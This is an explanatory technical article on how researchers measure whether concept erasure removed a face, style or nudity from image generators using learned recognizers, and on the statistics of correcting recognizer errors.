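# Certifying that an AI model has lost a capability when a learned recognizer is the judge

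## What removal means and why a recognizer is asked to confirm it

Removal means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces a chosen target, such as a particular person's face, nudity, a painter's style, a kind of object or a body of knowledge. Researchers call this unlearning or concept erasure. It should leave the model's other abilities unchanged. To test whether it worked, researchers prompt the edited model for the target many times and pass the outputs to a recognizer, a second trained model that classifies each output as containing the target or not. The recognition rate is the share of outputs classified as containing the target, and researchers treat a low rate as success.

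### From a prompt to a picture

Most of this research concerns image generators, and much of it still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. The program then fills a small grid, which represents the image in compressed form, with random noise. At each step, a network estimates the noise from the grid and the encoded prompt, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. After about 50 steps, the grid holds a clean compressed picture, and a decoder expands it to full size. Newer models such as FLUX use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds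 with one set of equations, since both start from noise and repeat a prediction that depends on the prompt.

The prompt gets its grip on the picture through a trick called guidance. The network estimates the noise twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference. Writing E for the network's estimate:

estimate used = E(no prompt) + α × [E(prompt) − E(no prompt)]

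The bracket is whatever the prompt adds, and α, often 7.5, says how much to amplify it.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned that bracket against the target. Their method, ESD (for Erased Stable Diffusion), keeps a frozen copy of the original model and retrains the working copy until its estimate for the target's name matches this:

new E(target) = E(no prompt) − η × [E(target) − E(no prompt)]

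With the sign flipped, the name pushes the picture away from the target. ESD needs only the name and 1,000 small updates, with no example pictures. Raising the strength η removes more of the target but also does more damage to other pictures. With nudity as the target, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered that accuracy by 34%.

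ESD does not specify what should appear in the target's place, but many other methods redirect the target to a substitute. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which can remove 100 targets at once, steers the prompt toward a broader category so that the output still looks natural. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the substitute, so "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". A well-edited model prompted for Obama should still return a portrait of somebody, perhaps somebody of the same age, build and profession in the same kind of room. The recognizer must tell that person from Obama, which is harder than telling Obama from a blank.

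### Why developers want removal

The usual reason to remove a face from a model is the person's right to their own likeness. Lu and colleagues mention celebrities' portrait rights and deepfakes, and *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) adds consent and the EU's data protection law. Sexual images are a second reason for removal. Gandikota and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to yield inappropriate pictures, and it returned 796 images with exposed body parts. Copyright is a third reason, because a prompt that names a living artist can yield passable imitations, and several artists had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion by early 2023. With language models the worry is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and the tests look different because the output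 is text.

Other ways to get the same result suit openly released models badly. Stable Diffusion first shipped with a filter that blocked unsafe images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. Retraining on cleaned data is slow and expensive, and Gandikota and colleagues put it at 150,000 GPU-hours. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, but it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the same prompts, compared with 134 for ESD.

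### Why a machine does the judging

In the strict sense, unlearning succeeds when the edited model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), a paper on making face recognizers forget people, states this standard but notes that a face recognizer retrained without someone's photographs could still match two photographs of that person. The standard is impractical for image generators. Retraining costs too much to repeat for every target, and, as Gandikota and colleagues observe, a concept like nudity comes from a large and unknown part of the training set, so nobody could say which images to leave out. Removal from an image generator therefore has to be judged by the model's outputs.

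Testing a removal method can require judging tens of thousands of images. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark with 206 targets, generates 30 images per prompt. For each celebrity it uses one prompt with the bare name, ten that attach another word to the name, and ten descriptions that leave the name out. Each removal method therefore requires 630 images per person and 31,500 for the benchmark's 50 celebrities, not counting the images used to check what the model has kept. People could in principle judge this many images, but I know of no paper here that attempts it.

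Gandikota and colleagues asked people to judge styles. Thirteen participants each gave about 170 ratings, on a five-point scale, of whether a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. ESD's pictures averaged 1.12 and the unedited model's 3.21. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, so human ratings are somewhat imprecise too. For whole object classes, the same team needed 55,000 images, 500 of each of ten classes from each of eleven models, and used an image classifier to judge them.

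A learned recognizer also makes results comparable across papers, because everyone can use the same one. Lu and colleagues built their celebrity test around the GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD), a face classifier that the GIF company GIPHY published in 2019. They picked 200 celebrities whom GCD identifies correctly in more than 99% of the unedited model's portraits. They removed up to 100 of them from the model and used the other 100 to check for collateral damage. Wei and colleagues likewise drew their celebrities from GCD's list of 2,300. But relying on GCD limits the test to people it already recognizes well and excludes private individuals, who arguably have the most to gain from removal.

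Each kind of target has its customary judges:

| Target | Usual judge | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| People | GIPHY Celebrity Detector | Picks the likeliest name from about 2,300 celebrities |
| People | ArcFace or a similar face-embedding model | Turns a face into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares it with those of reference faces |
| Nudity | NudeNet | Looks for exposed body parts |
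| Objects | Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 | Pick a category from a fixed list |
| Styles | Style classifiers, or general image-text models | Pick a style or an artist's name from a list |
| Logos and characters | Object detectors, or a vision-language model such as LLaVA | Find the logo, or answer a yes-or-no question about the image |

Papers from the autumn of 2026 use this list with small changes. Chatthee and colleagues use GCD for celebrities, NudeNet for nudity, an image-text model with 1,119 artist labels for styles, and LLaVA for characters and products. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, apply the same judges to video, running NudeNet on each frame. Shivam and colleagues use ArcFace for faces, as does *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (August 2026). Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet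 often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, but they kept GCD for faces.

Successful removal is now defined partly by the recognizer's output. Li and colleagues define the erasure rate, for a yes-or-no detector, as the fraction of generated images in which the detector does not find the target. This is a sound definition of a measurement, but it leaves open whether the erasure rate also measures the loss of a capability.

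### What a score of 2% can support

*GRACE* (September 2026) reports using its removal method to remove 20 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Afterward, the recognizer GCD's first guess was the removed person in 2.16% of images, compared with 90.37% for the original model. MACE, an older method, scored 1.97% on the same test. A reader could draw any of the following claims from the 2% figure, but each requires evidence beyond what supports the claim before it.

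1. "GCD named the removed person in 2% of the images." The reported figure supports this, as long as the reader knows what happened to images in which the software found no face. Such images can be common. Shivam and colleagues, testing their own method, found that face detection failed on 20.8% of outputs for removed people and on 3.4% of outputs for related people.

2. "About 2% of the images show the person." This needs the recognizer's error rates, checked against a reference judgment, usually by people. Xiang and colleagues looked at eight images from stress tests of their edited model that GCD had labelled Taylor Swift, and saw her in none of them. They were judging their own method, and in its favour. The opposite error, a likeness that the recognizer misses, turns up only if someone looks through the unflagged images as well.

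3. "This holds for each of the 20 people." An average cannot show that. With equal numbers of images per person, 2.16% overall is compatible with 43% for one person and zero for the other 19. Real results do vary this much: in the video tests of Wang and colleagues, an earlier method called VideoEraser averaged 25% over five public figures, with 3% for Donald Trump and 42% for Taylor Swift.

4. "The edit brought the rate down." Here the comparison with the original model does the work, and *GRACE* supplies it. Without it a low rate may mean nothing. When Wei and colleagues described celebrities in a short sentence instead of naming them, GCD recognized the right person in only 4% of images from the unedited model, which it recognized about 90% of the time when the prompt gave the name.

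5. "The model rarely depicts the person, however one asks." This takes prompts of many kinds. For everyday objects, Wei and colleagues found the target in 1.4% of MACE's images when the prompt named it and in 29.5% when a long description stood in for the name. For celebrities the same test is nearly uninformative, because the unedited model already does so badly on descriptions.

6. "The model cannot depict the person." Now the claim is about ability, and a sample of ordinary outputs says little about that. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD removes concepts permanently, even for users who hold the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues later tested ESD on Van Gogh's style. Under ordinary prompts the style classifier recognized it in 2% of images, and yet the team could recover the style from the edited model by other means more often than not.

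The purpose of the edit determines how far down this list someone has to go. A company that runs the model on its own servers may need only the claim about ordinary requests. Shivam and colleagues design their method for that setting and say that it does not resist users who control the code. A developer who publishes the weights cannot control how people use the model, so they need the claim about ability. A 2% recognition rate under ordinary prompts is weak evidence for that claim.

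## How an output becomes a verdict

A recognition rate is the result of several steps. The model generates an image from a prompt and a random seed, a detector looks for a face in it, and a recognizer names the face or compares it with photographs. A rule then turns the result into a yes or no, and the researchers average the answers. They make a choice at every step, and many of these choices change the published rate even when the model stays the same.

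### Prompts and seeds

The celebrity test of Lu and colleagues, which several later papers copy, uses five prompt templates: a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting and an official photo of the person, and an image of the person at a public event. The researchers run each template with several seeds, which are numbers that fix the starting noise. A new seed gives a new picture, and reusing a seed lets them compare the original and edited models from the same starting point. When they removed 100 people at once, they used five seeds per template to generate 25 images of each person, so each recognized image counts for 4% of that person's result. When they removed only Melania Trump, they generated 250 images of her.

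Small differences in set-up affect the score even before anyone edits the model. Lu and colleagues found that GCD recognized 93.88% of the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of the 100 people they meant to keep. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, got 89.12% with the same model and almost the same 100 people. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, got 89.8%. Tian and colleagues had added a negative prompt, a list of faults such as "blurry" and "bad hands" for the model to avoid. That may explain part of their gap, but they did not isolate the cause. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since the standard error of an average over 2,500 images is only about 0.6 points. The two removal methods that did best on retained celebrities in Tian and colleagues' tests scored 88.26% and 89.12%. A difference of a few points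 between methods from different papers therefore means very little.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

The face detector draws a box around each region that may be a face and gives it a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a cutoff. It then aligns each remaining face by locating five landmarks, normally the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the face until they are in standard positions. Without alignment, a tilted head or a tight crop could register as a difference in identity.

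What happens then depends on the type of recognizer. The classifier GCD gives each of its roughly 2,300 names a probability, while ArcFace produces an embedding of 512 numbers. The software compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Face-recognition software usually scales every embedding to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the similarity equals the top.

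*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* gives an example from a removal test on Arc2Face, an image generator that takes the ArcFace embedding of a photograph in place of a text prompt. (ArcFace is part of both the model and the test, which is a separate problem.) The edit redirects the removed person's embedding toward that of a substitute. To check the result, the author averaged the embeddings of three real photographs of each person that were not used in the edit or the generation. The software then took the largest face in each generated image and computed its similarity to that average.

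### Naming and verification

A recognizer outputs a probability or a similarity, which a rule must then turn into a verdict. Most papers that use a classifier apply closed-set naming, which counts an image as showing the removed person if that person's name has the highest probability. This rule returns a name even when the face belongs to nobody on the classifier's list, and it treats a top probability of 10% the same as one of 99%. The verdict also depends on who else is on the list. If the list includes a lookalike, a face that still resembles the removed person may get the lookalike's name, and the test then records a successful removal.

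In verification, the software compares the face with one person's reference photographs and reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Researchers usually derive the threshold from the false match rate, which is how often the recognizer matches photographs of two different people. The Arc2Face study ranked 23,856 pairs of photographs of different people by similarity and allowed at most 1% of them, or 238 pairs, to match. The threshold was therefore 0.1465, the similarity of the 238th most similar pair.

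The 1% false-match rate may not hold in the test. The calibration used pairs of photographs, while the test compared each image with an average of three. The 30 people in the test also had unusually close lookalikes, which should make false matches more common.

A high threshold is cautious when a recognizer controls access to a building, but lenient in a removal test, because more of the likenesses that remain after the edit score below it and count as other people. A developer who adopts a strict security setting without considering this makes the edit look more effective.

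The Arc2Face study requires both conditions. A generated face counts as the removed person only if that person is the closest of seven people in a small gallery and the similarity is at least 0.1465. Three invented faces show how the rules differ:

| Generated face | Similarity to removed person | Highest similarity to anyone else in the gallery | Closest person | Threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
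| Clear likeness of the removed person | 0.60 | 0.20 | Match | Match | Match |
| Substitute who resembles the removed person | 0.23 | 0.60 | No match | Match | No match |
| Stranger | 0.10 | 0.05 | Match | No match | No match |

The combined rule can never count more matches than either condition alone. This makes it harder to pass the test of whether the model can still draw the people it should keep, but easier to pass the test of whether it has lost the ability to draw the person it should forget.

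In the study's best result, the edit redirected each removed person to the least similar of three substitutes, and the recognition rate was 0% for all 30 people. Yet the median similarity between the generated faces and the removed person was 0.23, well above the threshold. At least half of the faces would have counted as matches if the threshold had been the only test.

I think the 0% is still defensible as a statement about which person the faces most resembled. All 710 detected faces were closest to the chosen substitute, and because the substitutes were among the removed person's closest lookalikes, an accurate picture of a substitute could easily clear such a low threshold. But the figure does not support the claim that the outputs no longer resemble the removed person.

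Some papers use different rules for the two halves of one test. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for two celebrities in one picture, one to remove and one to keep. The removed person counts as present whenever GCD ranks that name first, at any confidence. The other person counts as preserved only if GCD ranks the name first with a confidence of at least 0.9. Both choices work against the method under test, which is better than favoring it, but they make the results hard to compare with those of papers that set no minimum confidence. The published formula also gives each picture a single name, although the picture should contain two people, and does not specify which face the name belongs to.

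Nudity tests involve similar choices. Farashah and colleagues counted NudeNet detections with a confidence of at least 0.6 for most of their prompts, but used a threshold of 0.45 for one set, following earlier work. The count also depends on which body parts are included. Lu and colleagues reported 743 detections for the original model and 111 after their edit. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 381 of the 743 and 75 of the 111, so most of the remaining detections were not what people usually mean by nudity.

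### Images without a face

Farashah and colleagues treat an image without a detected face as "not recognized", so a method can lower its recognition rate by no longer drawing people. To expose this, they also reported how often GCD found a face in images of the removed celebrities, in tests that removed one, five or ten people:

| Method | Share of images with a detected face |
|---|---|
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% |
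| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% with one person removed, 82.8% with five |
| DES | 75.2% with ten people removed |
| SAFREE | 90.0% to 94.0% |
| UCE and GLoCE | Above 98% |
| TEA | At least 96.8% |

TEA, the team's own method, retrains only the text encoder, so that a prompt with the person's name produces nearly the same encoding as a similar prompt without it. Lu and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that ESD's outputs contained fewer faces. They too plotted the share of outputs with faces separately, and their overall score does not include it.

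The Arc2Face study drops images without a face before it computes anything. To see what the two conventions do, take 100 images of which 30 show no face and 14 are recognized as the removed person. If the 30 count as "not recognized", the rate is 14 out of 100, or 14%. If the researchers drop them, it is 14 out of 70, or 20%. In general:

rate among faces = rate among all images / share of images with a face

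Calculating the rate among only the images with a face, instead of among all images, multiplies it by about 1.5 for a method that draws a face in 66% of images but hardly changes it for one that draws a face in 96.8%. The switch can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose the first method has a rate of 3.5% among all images and the second has a rate of 4%. Among images with a face, their rates are 5.3% and 4.1%, so the second method now has the lower rate.

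Which figure is better depends on the claim. The 14% describes how often someone who requests the person receives a recognizable picture. The 20% describes how often a face still belongs to that person when the model draws one, which is closer to whether the model has lost the ability. Neither figure accounts for faces that the detector missed, for instance because they were distorted or turned away. If all 30 images without a detected face really showed the removed person, the rate would be 44%. The simplest remedy is to publish all three counts: 14 recognized, 56 with some other face and 30 with no detected face.

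The detector's cutoff determines how many images fall into the last group. The Arc2Face study set it at 0.1 for generated images instead of the conventional 0.5, which in preliminary tests had discarded so many faces that the results mostly reflected detection failures. With the lower cutoff, the detector found a face in 710 of the 720 images in the study's best condition, so dropping the other ten made almost no difference. But some of the extra boxes a low cutoff lets through may contain poor faces or no face at all, and these will rarely match anyone. If researchers drop images without a detected face, such boxes enlarge the denominator and lower the recognition rate.

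### Combining removal and retention

A model that produces only noise would have a recognition rate of zero, so papers also test people whom the edit should leave alone. Lu and colleagues combine the two results into one score. If E is the share of images in which GCD names the removed person, and R is the corresponding share for retained people, the score is the harmonic mean of 1 − E and R:

H = 2 / [1 / (1 − E) + 1 / R]

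After MACE had removed 100 celebrities, E was 4.31% and R was 84.56%. So 1 − E was 0.9569, and H = 2 / (1/0.9569 + 1/0.8456) = 0.8978, or 89.78%. For the original model, E was 96.48% and R was 93.88%, so H was 6.79%. H is a harmonic mean, so it stays low unless both 1 − E and R are high. An ordinary average of the two would have given the original model almost 49%, although it had removed nobody.

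However, the score does not show which part is low. Lu and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of their method. One scored 46.72% because it mostly failed to remove anyone, with E at 67.79% and R at 85.05%. Another scored 48.66% because it also removed most of the people it should have kept, with E at 0.08% and R at 32.16%.

The equal weighting is also a value judgment. If MACE had reduced E from 4.31% to zero, its score would have risen by less than two points, about as much as if it had raised R from 84.6% to 87.9%. A person who wants their face out of the model would probably not accept the second improvement in place of the first. For certifying a removal, E matters much more than H and should be reported separately.

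The order of averaging can matter too. The Arc2Face study computes a harmonic mean for each of its 30 removed people and then averages the 30 scores. When the edit redirected each person to their nearest lookalike, the average was 50.34%. Applying the formula once to the overall averages, a recognition rate of 51.94% and a retention rate of 88.79%, would have given about 62%. The per-person method gives a lower result because anyone the recognizer still finds in every image scores zero, however well the model draws everybody else.

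An average over seeds also hides occasional failures, so the same study reports a worst-case measure. For each input photograph, the author ran eight seeds and checked whether at least one of the resulting faces matched the removed person. With the middle-ranked of the three substitutes, the average recognition rate was 2.64%, but the worst-case rate was 6.67%, or 6 of 90 photographs. The worst-case rate is more relevant if users can retry, as they nearly always can.

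### Choosing people the recognizer already knows

Researchers select test cases before any of these steps, and their selection affects all of them. Tian and colleagues took their 50 removed celebrities from Lu and colleagues' list, which had a 99% entry requirement. GLoCE is an earlier removal method whose two-person test Shi and colleagues adapted. Its developers applied the filter to prompts, keeping a prompt only if GCD recognized both people in the original model's picture with a confidence of at least 0.99.

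Such filters are useful because a drop is easy to see and to attribute to the edit when the original model starts near 100%.

But results for these easy cases may not carry over to people whom the model draws less clearly. Even for the selected celebrities, GCD scored somewhat below 99% in Lu and colleagues' main test, recognizing 96.48% of the original model's pictures of the people to be removed and 93.88% of its pictures of the others. The sketches and oil paintings among the five templates may explain some of the difference. Some of it may also be regression to the mean, since celebrities chosen for their top scores on one set of images should score slightly lower on the next. And a recognizer that performs well on clear portraits from the original model may do worse on the edited model's output.

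The Arc2Face study made the opposite selection, taking from 5,956 people the 30 whose three nearest neighbours were closest to them in ArcFace's embedding space, the hardest 0.5%. Its recognition rate of 51.94% for the nearest substitute therefore applies to people with very close lookalikes. The author presents the test as a way to find failures and does not estimate how common they are. The rate should not be compared with MACE's 4.31%, because the two tests differ in the generator, the recognizer, the decision rule and the treatment of missing faces, and they chose people for opposite reasons.

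## What a low recognition rate says about the true rate

A recognizer flags some outputs that do not show the target and misses some that do. If the recognition rate is 5%, the true presence rate (the share of outputs that really show the target) could therefore be lower than 5% or much higher. Calculating the true rate from the recognition rate requires the recognizer's sensitivity (Se), which is the share of outputs containing the target that it flags, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of outputs without the target that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the reference judgment of what each output shows.

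Suppose an edited model produces 1,000 images and 100 of them show the removed person. A recognizer with a sensitivity of 40% flags 40 of those. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9 false alarms. The recognition rate is therefore 4.9%, although the true presence rate is 10%. Writing p for the true presence rate and q for the recognition rate:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

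The first product is the correct detections and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen introduced it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for use in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease. Researchers now also apply it to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct the scores one language model gives another's answers.

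With a recognition rate of 5% and a specificity of 99%, the top of the fraction is 0.04. A sensitivity of 95% makes the bottom 0.94, so p is about 4.3%. A sensitivity of 40% makes the bottom 0.39, so p is about 10.3%. Other combinations spread the answer further:

| True presence rate when the recognition rate is 5% | Sp = 97% | Sp = 99% | Sp = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se = 95% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
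| Se = 70% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Se = 40% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Se = 20% | 11.8% | 21.1% | 25.0% |

Lee and colleagues show that false alarms and misses cancel when the true rate equals (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For a recognizer with 95% sensitivity (Se) and 99% specificity (Sp), the point is 16.7%, so a successful removal will tend to look slightly worse than it is. If sensitivity is only 40%, the point drops to 1.6%, and almost any removal looks better than it is.

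### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1. If J is zero, the recognizer flags the same share of outputs whether or not they show the target, so its score gives no information about p. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that Rogan and Gladen would not call such a procedure a test. A J just above zero is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the recognition rate. At a J of 0.39, a one-point error shifts the estimate by about 2.6 points.

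The estimate can also be negative, which happens when the recognition rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. For example, *GRACE* reported a recognition rate of 2.16% for 20 removed celebrities. If GCD's specificity had been measured at 97% on other images, and its sensitivity at 95%, the corrected rate would be −0.9%. Chance can produce a small negative value, but a clearly negative one, as Edwards and colleagues point out, means that the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed result, perhaps because they were measured on a different kind of sample. Rounding it up to zero and reporting a perfect removal would hide this problem.

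### Zero recognitions

Many removal papers report a rate of exactly zero. If the recognizer's true flagging rate is q and the outputs are independent, the chance of no flags in n outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large n it is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

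Zero recognitions in 500 outputs thus put the upper limit on q at 0.6%. The limit on the true presence rate p is higher if the recognizer misses things. With perfect specificity, q is p × Se, so at a sensitivity of 40% the limit on p is 0.6% / 0.4, or 1.5%. People who make no mistakes would establish the same limit by checking 200 outputs and finding nothing, so each output that the recognizer passes counts as 40% of an output that they pass.

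The 1.5% limit also depends on the recognizer's sensitivity being exactly 40%. If that estimate came from 50 hand-labelled likenesses, of which the recognizer caught 20, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 28%, which would raise the limit to about 2.2%.

Tian and colleagues reported a recognition rate of 0.00% in 1,250 images, 25 for each of 50 removed celebrities. The upper limit on the average recognition rate is therefore about 0.24%. But someone who wants to know about their own face has only 25 images to go on, so the upper limit on their recognition rate is 11%. If the recognizer's sensitivity is 40%, the upper limit on how often their face actually appears is 28%.

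Methods that all score zero can also look equal when the test is too small to separate them. Six of the ten methods that Shi and colleagues compared scored 0.00% for Anna Kendrick. The published rates are multiples of two-thirds of a percentage point, which fits 150 images per person, so any of the six could have a true recognition rate of up to 2%. GLoCE scored 1.33%, apparently two recognized images, which is too few to show reliably that it is worse than those six.

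All these limits assume that the outputs are independent, but they are not. Images of the same person share whatever the edit did to that person, and images from the same prompt template share its composition. A standard approximation corrects for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 500 outputs are 25 images each of 20 people and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is then 5.8, so the 500 images carry about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the limit on q rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. If the edit either works completely or fails completely for each person, there are only 20 independent observations and the limit is 14%. The correction matters most for claims about untested people, and the limit applies to them only if they resemble the people tested.

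### Why sensitivity changes with the edit

A recognizer's sensitivity on the original model's pictures is the wrong value to use, although it is convenient to measure because the target is plentiful and easy to label there. GCD's sensitivity on those pictures would be high, since the usual test uses celebrities it already recognizes well.

Some edits remove a person's likeness only partly. The model may then produce a face with the right hair and jaw but the wrong eyes, or a recognizable person in a distorted picture. People may still see who it is, even though the recognizer's similarity score falls below the threshold. Developers may add to the problem if they choose settings by the recognizer's score, since that favors edits that leave likenesses the recognizer misses.

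The effect on the published result follows from the first equation, which also reads q = (1 − Sp) + p × J. If specificity stays the same, the drop in the recognition rate splits into two parts:

q(before) − q(after) = J(before) × [p(before) − p(after)] + p(after) × [J(before) − J(after)]

The first part of the drop in the recognition rate is real removal. The second is the fall in the recognizer's sensitivity, multiplied by the share of outputs that still show the target. The recognition rate alone does not show how much each part contributes.

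For example, suppose the original model shows the person in 95% of outputs and the recognizer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The recognition rate is then 90.3%. After the edit, the person still appears in 30% of outputs, but sensitivity has fallen to 40%, so the recognition rate is 12.7%. Of the 77.6-point drop, 61.1 points come from removal and 16.5 from lost sensitivity. Correcting the 12.7% with the error rates measured on the original model gives an estimated presence rate of 12.4%, less than half the true 30%. In the extreme case, the person still appears in 95% of outputs, but the edit makes the likenesses unreadable to the recognizer. If sensitivity falls to 5%, the recognition rate falls to 4.8%, which most papers would report as a success.

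The recognition rate for people who should remain in the model provides a rough check. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the method AdvUnlearn also reached 0.00% for removed celebrities, but GCD then recognized only 2.84% of the images of celebrities it should have kept, down from 89%. Either the model had stopped drawing those people or it drew them too badly for GCD to name. In both cases, the 0.00% is little evidence of a targeted removal. A high rate for retained people suggests that the faces are generally good enough to recognize, but it does not show how well GCD handles half-removed ones.

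Medicine calls this problem spectrum bias. *Quantifying previous SARS-CoV-2 infection through mixture modelling of antibody levels* describes how researchers usually measured the sensitivity of Covid antibody tests on recent patients with symptoms. These patients had more antibodies than most people who had been infected, so the tests looked more sensitive than they were and surveys underestimated past infection. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* measured the effect by comparing a full cohort of 4,185 people with the 615 whose antibody measurements were clearly high or clearly absent. Using only the clear cases raised the tests' measured sensitivity by 2 to nearly 10 points, and one test reached 100%.

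A partial remedy is to match the validation samples to the population being tested. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba* used validation samples from Boston but mixed them so that 80% came from mild cases and 20% from severe ones, the proportions its team expected in Juba, South Sudan. The estimated sensitivity was 65.5%. The equivalent for capability removal would be a validation set with the same mixture of clear and faint likenesses as the edited model's outputs. But nobody knows that mixture without looking at the outputs, so it is simpler to label them directly.

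How much a recognizer's errors change on edited models has to be measured, but a related result on AI judges is reason for caution. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The correction made the comparison worse because it divided by a J that was wrong for at least one of the models.

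Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen partly because it stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. An edit to remove a capability is meant to change the share of outputs with the target, which the formula handles well, but it probably changes the judge's error rates too.

### How many outputs people must label

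Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Let the recognizer score n outputs, and let people label m₁ outputs that contain the target and m₀ that do not. For separate, independent samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and p² is close to zero, so errors in specificity matter much more than equally large errors in sensitivity.

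Edwards and colleagues give an example in which uncertainty about a test's error rates makes the corrected result very imprecise. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A validation study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

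Removal tests work in the same range of low rates. If the recognizer with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 5% of 1,000 outputs, the corrected rate is 10.3%. When sensitivity and specificity are estimated from 100 labelled outputs with the target and 100 without, that rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 17%. Even showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 target-free outputs with no false alarms, by the same 3/n rule as before.

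Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the labels between outputs with and without the target. For a recognition rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, their rule gives eight or nine outputs without the target for every one with it. The rule assumes that both error rates are low. At 40% sensitivity, minimizing the variance directly gives a ratio of less than two to one, so many more of the labeled outputs should contain the target.

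Those examples are hard to find, because a reasonably successful edit leaves few of them. If the target appears in about 10% of outputs, people must look through about 1,000 random outputs to find 100. By then they have measured the true presence rate directly, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Using the same 1,000 labels to correct the recognizer gives a less precise estimate, with a standard error of about 1.5 points even with an unlimited number of machine-scored outputs.

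Correcting a judge's results for its error rates helps least when the true rate is near zero, as it is after a successful removal. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone for the same labelling effort. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%. If both are 99%, it must be between about 1% and 99%. At 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, no true rate meets the condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition, though a judge on an easier benchmark did.

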